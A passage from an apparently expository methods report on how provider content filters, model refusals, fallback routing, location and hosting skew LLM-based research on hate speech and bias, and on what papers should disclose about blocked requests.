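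### API or web page

Some researchers type their prompts into a chatbot's web page instead of using the API, and their results may differ from API results even on the same day. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements and questions about religion, politics, hate, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the web pages and the APIs. They collected all the answers from California during one week in October 2025. They entered the web prompts by hand because the sites blocked their automated browser.

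Two of the researchers then judged which answer in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or evasive. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same. The table gives the number of statements, out of 100, for which each judge found one route stricter.

| Judge | Gemini: API stricter | Gemini: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
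| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web interfaces are consistently more restrictive than the APIs. All three sets of judgments (human, GPT-4o and Claude) point that way, but the human judges found a difference of only two statements for each model. Chance could easily explain that difference, and could also explain the gaps GPT-4o found. Only Claude found large gaps, and it agreed with the human judges on just 14% of the statements when judging ChatGPT's answers. A separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, found the API stricter for Gemini (89% of answers moderated, against 78% on the web) and the web far stricter for ChatGPT (86%, against 26% through the API).

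The results for hate speech are unclear because Gemini's two routes were equally strict in GPT-4o's assessment, but the discussion describes the API as stricter.

Answer lengths are firmer evidence that the two routes are not equivalent. Gemini's answers averaged 2,333 characters through the API and 1,746 on the web, while ChatGPT's averaged 1,389 through the API and 2,752 on the web. The researchers think the companies use different generation settings for the two routes. Whatever the cause, a researcher who designs a codebook in the chat window and then runs it through the API has tested it on a different service from the one that produces the data.

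The team had also wanted Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons. The same model had just responded to all 100 statements through the same API, but each judging prompt contained both a sensitive statement and two answers to it. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the blocking. According to Google's later documentation, the adjustable filters are off by default for this model, so the cause may have been a fixed protection or the model's own refusal. Judges from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore assessed the answers without one from Google.

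### Country, language and host

Most of the same team ran a much larger test of location in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. They wrote 1,118 provocative statements and questions, translated them into 13 languages, and used virtual private networks to send them from 12 countries. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. They separated "hard moderation", a complete refusal or an empty reply, from "soft moderation", which includes evasions, long disclaimers and false statements.

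The team counted a broad range of replies as soft moderation, including ones where Gemini explained why it disagreed with someone who wrote that gay people are a burden to society. Few of these replies would leave a gap in a dataset, so the totals below are not block rates.

Requests from Russia were moderated most often, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. OpenAI's and Google's models were not available in Russia, so the Russian figure for commercial APIs comes from DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest overall moderation rate in the study and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the mix of models could account for much of Russia's higher rate.

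In one study, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when the requests came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The researchers sent each request only once, but the gap between India and Brazil is too large to be due to chance. Two research groups using the same model and statements in those countries could therefore report quite different results. The study can't show which part of the service responds to location. When the researchers told a downloaded model, Qwen 2.5, where the user was, its behavior didn't change noticeably.

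Moderation also varied by language, from 22.4% for Portuguese to 33.8% for Zulu across all models. German had the highest rate of outright refusals (13.3%), and Zulu had the highest rate of soft moderation (24.9%). The researchers suggest that models were trained on little Zulu text and respond cautiously. A study that compares hate speech across languages could therefore lose more records in one language than in another.

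The team could test the effect of hosting directly with DeepSeek V3, because it could use the company's API and also run the published model on its own servers. According to the paper's summary and conclusion, DeepSeek moderated more when it ran locally, but the detailed results show the opposite for soft moderation.

| DeepSeek V3 | Company's API | Team's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft moderation | 26.8% | 23.2% |
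| Hard moderation | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Statements about religion in China, both kinds | 41.4% | About 24% |

Only hard moderation was higher locally, by half a percentage point. The summary gives a relative difference of 15.2%, which matches the gap between 26.8% and 23.2%, so it probably reverses the two versions. The large gap on Chinese religion also fits the detailed results. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online service may have additional safety layers.

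### When a second model answers

Anthropic's optional fallback feature, described in its November 2026 documentation, can fill the gaps that the company's filter leaves, but the dataset then contains answers from more than one model.

1. The researcher adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request, and either names up to three other models or chooses "default".
2. The requested model's safety classifier blocks the request. Other failures, such as an overloaded server, don't trigger the fallback.
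3. The API sends the same request to the next model. With "default", Anthropic chooses that model according to the category of the block, and some categories have no replacement.
4. The researcher receives one ordinary response, which names the model that answered.
5. If the conversation continues with the setting on, later turns can go straight to the second model for about an hour.

When a filter switches a conversation to another model, the switch can affect records that no filter would have blocked. For example, a researcher might label 1,000 posts with Claude Fable 5 in 20 conversations of 50 posts each, so that the model can refer to its earlier decisions. In five of the conversations, post 12 triggers the classifier and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Posts 13 to 50 may then go directly to Opus too, even if they are harmless. If so, Opus labels 39 posts in each of those conversations,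 195 in total, but the paper attributes all 1,000 labels to Fable.

A researcher who checks for the wrong sign of a switch to Opus would count five labels from that model instead of 195. Evidence of the switch appears in three parts of the API response.

| Part of the response | What it reveals | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "model" | Which model produced the returned answer | In a streamed answer that switches partway, the opening event names only the first model |
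| A "fallback" block in the content | Which model stopped, which took over, and the category of the block | Later turns that go straight to the second model don't have one |
| "usage.iterations" | Every attempt, with "fallback_message" marking the second model | The entry also appears when the second model's classifier blocks the request too, so the stop reason matters |

With streaming, a single answer can contain text from two models. If the classifier intervenes partway through, the second model continues from the text the first has already written. This matters little for a one-word label but could matter for a generated story or a long explanation. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the second model starts over.

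The feature makes exact repetition harder in other ways. Anthropic can change which fallback model "default" selects, and it doesn't publish the choice for each model. The hour-long routing is not guaranteed, so the service may try the first model again at any turn. If the second model is overloaded, the researcher gets the original block instead of an answer. The same post could therefore be labelled by Fable, by Opus or not at all, depending on its place in a conversation and how busy the service is. Naming the fallback model and sending each post separately removes most of this variation.

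Many large labelling projects won't have this problem, because the feature doesn't work with Anthropic's cheaper batch service or with Claude Haiku 5.5. Researchers who resubmit blocked items to another model by hand create the same mixture, but they are more likely to remember doing it.

### Downloadable models as a remedy

A downloaded model solves several of these problems. The researcher keeps a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so no provider can update them or add a filter. Another team can run the same copy years later, although word sampling and software differences can still change individual answers.

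Running the larger models on one's own hardware is expensive. Lipphardt and colleagues ran theirs on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers without such hardware often rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, and so again depend on a company's filters and updates, as DeepSeek's two sets of results suggest.

Refusals learned in training remain in the downloaded weights. They were an obstacle for *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), which built a benchmark for content moderation. *GMP* tested more than 20 models but excluded OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-oss 20B, because they so often failed to answer. In one task, models had to list every kind of violation in 1,400 texts. In the other, they applied four sets of rules to 2,000 texts, and some of those rules allowed language that models usually treat as harmful.

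| Share of items without a usable answer | GPT-oss 120B | GPT-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|
| List all violations | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| Rules for news livestream comments | 45.6% | 93.8% |
| Rules for esports chat | 39.3% | 93.6% |
| Rules for shopping reviews | 37.9% | 93.8% |
| Rules for a coding forum | 12.7% | 32.9% |

The last four rows cover the same 2,000 texts, yet both models failed about a third as often under the coding forum's rules as under the shopping review rules. So offensive content alone can't explain the failures, and a researcher might recover many records by rewording the instructions.

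Most of the failures were empty replies, which Dong and colleagues interpret as refusals caused by safety training. That is plausible for models that OpenAI trained to be cautious, but an empty reply is weaker evidence of refusal than a sentence that declines the task, because a fault in reading the model's output or a filter at a hosting company would also produce an empty reply.

Other open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, answered reliably enough to stay in the benchmark. The choice of model therefore matters more than whether it is downloadable. A pilot on a few hundred of the project's own texts would reveal a failure rate like that of GPT-oss. A model that answers reliably in one study may still refuse in another. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produced every refusal in the study of bias against North Koreans described earlier. But because the weights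 are fixed, a second team can run the same model on the same prompts and measure those refusals again.

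## What papers disclose and what a reader needs to know

A team replicating a study can trace a difference in results to a filter only if the original team recorded what the filter did. Some researchers mention blocked requests in one line of an appendix, while others account for each one.

### Five disclosures, from one line to a full inspection

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked models from four companies to write ordinary texts, such as travel blogs and tutorials, and measured how much of each text already existed on the web. In the last line of their appendix on refusals, they write that they discarded answers lost to "unavoidable API errors", such as content filters mistakenly flagging a prompt. Readers can't tell how many answers were lost this way or which models were affected. The loss was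 probably small because the prompts were so harmless, but the paper doesn't report this.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gives a completion rate for each of 19 models. Törnberg asked the models yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts, such as whether someone is intelligent or lazy. Paired texts differed only in the person's name in the first experiment and only in dialect (standard American English or African American Vernacular English) in the second. Törnberg dropped refusals and any other answers that the script couldn't read as yes or no. Most models answered almost everything, but six lost a large share of their answers in one of the experiments.

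| Model | Answers missing, names | Answers missing, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0% | 6.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.2% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 20.0% |

The paper's text mislabels the first three models' completion rates (69.6%, 80.0% and 82.0%) as missing rates. If they were missing rates, those three models alone would be missing about 271,000 answers, but the whole experiment is missing only 85,479.

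Törnberg sees no sign that the missing answers distort the results. Dropping them would cause bias only if refusals were related to what the answers would have been, and the prompts asked about the text rather than the author's identity. Most models rarely refused, and none refused one dialect noticeably more than the other. Results from the three models with the most missing answers about names also went in the same direction as results from the rest.

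Some of these arguments are weak. The study's main finding is that names change a model's answers even when nobody asks about identity, so a name could also change the chance of a refusal. The low refusal rates of some models don't explain why three others lost so many answers, and those three account for roughly nine-tenths of the losses in the names experiment.

The dialect comparison can understate differences in how often each dialect causes refusals, because each request contained ten texts in a random mix of dialects. If one text caused a refusal, the model gave no answer for any of the ten, so both dialects lost answers. If only the texts in African American Vernacular English caused refusals and a model lost a quarter of its answers, it would lose about 27% of the answers for that dialect and 23% for the other.

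The cause of the losses is also unclear. A note to the table of models attributes them to safety filtering and refusals on questions about negative traits, whereas the text suggests that three models had trouble with the required output format. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of its answers in the names experiment but none in the dialect experiment, which also asked about laziness, drug use and prison. The Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The questions alone therefore can't explain the losses, and the texts, the names or the layout of the requests must have mattered. If the names mattered, the losses are related to what the study measures.

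Most differences between names are small enough for unevenly missing answers to matter. Suppose a model would call 10% of people aggressive regardless of name. If 40% of its "yes" answers about people with White names went missing, along with 30% of all its other answers, it would seem to call 10% of people with Black names aggressive but only 8.7% of people with White names. This false gap of 1.3 percentage points is about as large as the average 1.2-point gap Törnberg reports for that question.

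One such model would hardly change an average over 19, though, and 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. Some of the dialect gaps are also far too large for missing answers to explain. On average, models were 77 percentage points less likely to call a text's tone professional if it was in African American Vernacular English. If a model with that gap were missing a quarter of its answers to the question, the true gap would still be at least 33 points. The main conclusions therefore hold up, but the separate results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other models in the table are less certain. Törnberg has published the data, so someone may be able to count the missing answers by name and question, which would help.

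In *MultiQ&A*, Cho and Watson (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 376,201 quiz questions in five ways and answer every version, which produced about 2.3 million answers. They reported 2,293 failures caused by content filtering, 1,212 on prompts and 1,081 on outputs.

That is only 0.1% of the answers, but the failures Cho and Watson list for each dataset are very uneven. MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, had about 40 failures per 1,000 questions. PIQA, which asks about everyday tasks such as cutting up a watermelon, had about 30, and the maths problems in MathQA had about two. The results cover 565 fewer MMLU questions and 490 fewer PIQA questions than the paper says those datasets contain. A single failure may therefore often have removed a question and all its rewordings.

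The error names Cho and Watson report are less informative. Failures on outputs appear as "AttributeError", a general Python error that means the script tried to use an attribute that didn't exist. This is consistent with Azure, which returns a blocked answer without text, but Cho and Watson don't name the host or the filter settings in their account of the failures.

If the script records the cause of such errors when they occur, researchers don't have to infer it later. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* recorded provider blocks in their own field. The study asked four models on Azure to state their safety rules, then tested whether they followed them. It counted a block as a refusal, so a model that claimed to refuse all requests of some kind was scored as following that rule when Azure's filter stopped the request.

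OpenAI's o4-mini ranked as the most consistent model and refused 94% of the harmful prompts in their original wording. Readers need the number of blocks for each model to know how many of these refusals came from the filter. Llama 3.3 refused only 56% of the prompts, with blocks counted as refusals. If the same filter checked the prompts for all four models, it blocked at most 56% of them, so it can't alone explain o4-mini's score.

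Of the five papers, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) gives the fullest account. It tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that browse the web and read files, and compared three scaffolds, the programs that let a model plan and use tools. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 348 failed, and Starace gives the reason for every failure. A software fault involving Anthropic's API caused 314 failures, filter blocks caused 15, overlong prompts caused 13, and a page limit on PDF files caused 6.

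The filter blocked an answer 28 times, including retries, and affected only Anthropic's models. Starace prints the two blocked questions and lists the model, the scaffold and the point in the conversation for each block. The answer to one question is the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson single, and the answer to the other is a word deleted from a federal court rule. Neither question is harmful.

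According to the error message, the filter stopped the model's output. Both questions could lead a model to quote existing text, so the cause may be a filter that blocks models from reproducing lyrics or other documents. The logs can't confirm this because they don't include the model's unfinished reasoning.

Fifteen lost attempts could hardly have changed the results, but the software fault did. Starace therefore scored the study in three ways.

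| How Starace treated failed attempts | Gap between best and worst scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions |
|---|---|
| Counted all failures as wrong | 14 points |
| Left out attempts with the software fault | 28 points |
| Used only questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once | 14 points |

Readers who each saw only one of these results might disagree by a factor of two about how much scaffolds matter. The same approach would work for a study that lost hundreds of records to a filter.

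These five papers are only examples, so they can't show how common each kind of disclosure is. No survey seems to have counted how often papers report filter settings or blocked items. The closest is *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), which examined 286 papers. It found that 92% named the model but only 16% gave its exact version, and that 70% reported at least one configuration setting. In computational social science, *Large Language Model Hacking* recorded which models 93 papers used and whether they validated the labels.

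### What reporting guidelines ask for

GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences, is the guideline most relevant to research on hate and discrimination. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Its 14 core items do not include the settings of a provider-side filter or the number of blocked requests, but researchers could mention them under two of the items.

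One of these covers customization and includes a tick box for "Other adaptations (e.g., safety mechanisms)". The item is for reporting what researchers added to a standard model, so those who left the default filter on would probably tick "Base model" instead. The other covers post-processing, including how researchers handled "null responses" and whether they excluded any data. A blocked record is a null response, but the item doesn't require researchers to report how many there were or what caused them. An optional ethics item mentions content filters as a safeguard against harmful outputs, not as a source of missing data.

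Researchers can fill in the checklist and still lose the evidence needed to count blocks. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how well models predict people's survey answers. In the completed checklist, the researchers disclose that they kept the extracted answers for all runs but not the complete API responses. If the filter blocked anything, the error codes may be gone.

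The TRIPOD-LLM guideline covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for health care. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, according to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a similar guideline for health economics. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) reproduces several of the items. Under these, authors should report settings such as the seed, temperature and maximum length, and the date on which a closed model ran. The reproduced items don't mention filters, though an author could reasonably list them with the other settings.

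An extra item would not be much work for authors who already use such checklists. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests models on summarising clinical evidence, goes through every item in TRIPOD-LLM and gives a reason wherever an item doesn't apply.

Guidelines in other fields ask for similar details. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) advises political and social scientists to report the exact models, call dates, mode of access, settings and prompts. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the exact version, configuration and study date. It also recommends reporting default parameters, which, read broadly, could include a default filter. It tells reviewers to ask for clarification when a paper is vague about its use of a model, so a reviewer could already ask about blocked records.

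### A minimum disclosure

Readers need seven pieces of information about the filter, and a script can save most of them. Suppose a team uses a model to label 6,000 English posts as hateful or not hateful, half of them about Muslims and half about disabled people.

| What to report | Entry for the invented dataset | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product, region and dates | Azure OpenAI, Sweden Central, 2–6 November 2026 | Companies that sell the same model use different filters and change them |
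| Model version, and the model that answered | GPT-5, version 2025-08-07, for all 5,760 labels | A fallback model may have produced some labels |
| Filter settings and any special approval | Microsoft.DefaultV2; the team did not apply for an exemption | Another team may have a stricter or weaker filter |
| Raw error codes | 210 prompts with status 400 and "content_filter"; 21 timeouts, all answered on a retry | A blank cell could be a block or a lost connection |
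| Blocked posts by group and, where known, label | 150 about Muslims, 60 about disabled people (details below) | The bias depends on which posts are missing |
| Scoring rule | The main results leave out posts without a label | The rule can change a result or a ranking |
| Results under at least one other rule | Human coders labelled the missing posts | Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the rule |

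The model itself refused to label another 30 posts, so 240 posts have no label. The team reports these refusals separately from the filter's blocks and has human coders read all 240 posts.

| | About Muslims | About disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Blocked by the filter | 150 | 60 |
| Blocked posts that coders call hateful | 110 | 35 |
| Refused by the model | 20 | 10 |
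| Refused posts that coders call hateful | 12 | 4 |
| Labelled by the model | 2,830 | 2,930 |
| Labelled hateful by the model | 566 | 293 |
| Hateful share, missing posts left out | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Hateful share, coders' labels added | 22.9% | 11.1% |
| Worst-case range | 18.9–24.5% | 9.8–12.1% |

The filter blocked 5% of the posts about Muslims and 2% of those about disabled people. Leaving out the blocked posts makes hate look less common for both groups. It also understates the gap between them, which is 10.0 percentage points without those posts and 11.9 points when they are included with the coders' labels. Even if none of the blocked posts about Muslims were hateful and all of those about disabled people were, the hateful share would be 6.8 points higher for Muslims. The conclusion that posts about Muslims are more often hateful therefore holds whether or not the blocked posts were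 hateful. Readers could not check any of this if the paper reported only that the filter blocked 3.5% of the posts.

Adding the coders' labels assumes that people and the model apply the codebook in the same way. The team can test this by having the coders also label a random sample of the posts the model answered. The team should also report how many posts it put in each request and whether the codebook was in the system message, since both can affect what the filter blocks. A full copy of the prompt, which many guidelines already call for, would usually show both details.

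For a generated dataset, a research team would report how many requests it made about each group, how many attempts it allowed, and how many usable texts remained after each check. Zhang and colleagues give some of this detail by model. Their second check for refusals caught outputs that a count of explicit refusals would have missed. These made up another 8.6% of outputs overall, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude.

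The team has to plan this before sending the first request, because nobody can recover error codes from a finished spreadsheet of labels. The simplest method is to save every complete response. If the texts are confidential interviews, a complete response may contain personal details. In that case, the script can save only the status, the stop reason, the filter's grades and the model's name.

### When disclosure can do harm

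Small counts can identify people. Suppose the dataset includ 180 posts about Sikhs from a forum for one small town, and the filter blocked three of them. Members of the forum might well guess who wrote those three. The team can report "fewer than five" instead, but if it also publishes the exact number blocked for every other group and for the whole dataset, readers can recover the missing number by subtraction. To prevent this, the team would have to round the total as well or combine the Sikh posts with those about another small group. Each further breakdown, by label, platform or date, creates more small counts.

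Publishing the blocked posts would help other researchers the most, because they could reread the posts, challenge the coders' labels and test other filters on the same material. Cho and Watson suggest adding their blocked questions to datasets that test content filters. But publishing the blocked posts from a hate-speech study would recirculate some of the worst abuse in the corpus, including slurs and threats, sometimes with the names of the people they targeted.

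Releasing post identifiers and counts without the text avoids most of that harm. Another team can use the identifiers to fetch the posts from the platform. The team can't retrieve posts that users have since deleted, which protects those users but makes the study harder to repeat. Platforms also remove abusive posts, so hateful posts will probably be missing more often than others, the same kind of selective loss that the filter caused.

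Identifiers don't make the authors anonymous either, because on a public network an identifier usually leads to the post and the account behind it. A public list of blocked posts would list the woman who described her brother being abused on the bus alongside people who write such abuse. The team can replace the platform's identifiers with random numbers and share the key, along with the text if necessary, only with researchers who sign an agreement. Readers without access would still have the counts.

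Detailed results could also help people evade a filter. Providers have good reason to keep the workings of their classifiers private, because someone who knows which words raise a score can avoid them. In a research dataset, the hateful posts that passed the filter are more useful for evading it than the blocked posts, especially if their severity grades are included. A researcher can publish the number of posts at each grade without showing which wording got through.

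The seven items in the minimum disclosure require no secret information. Microsoft publishes its filter settings, and the block counts describe what happened to one dataset. Anyone with an Azure account can already learn more about the filter's limits by sending it test sentences than by reading those counts.

Researchers can't report a filter's version unless the provider discloses it. Providers give their models version numbers or dates but may not do the same for filters, as Donoher found when asking Microsoft for a list of changes. With a version number or the date of the last update, readers could tell whether two studies used the same filter, and providers wouldn't have to explain how it works.
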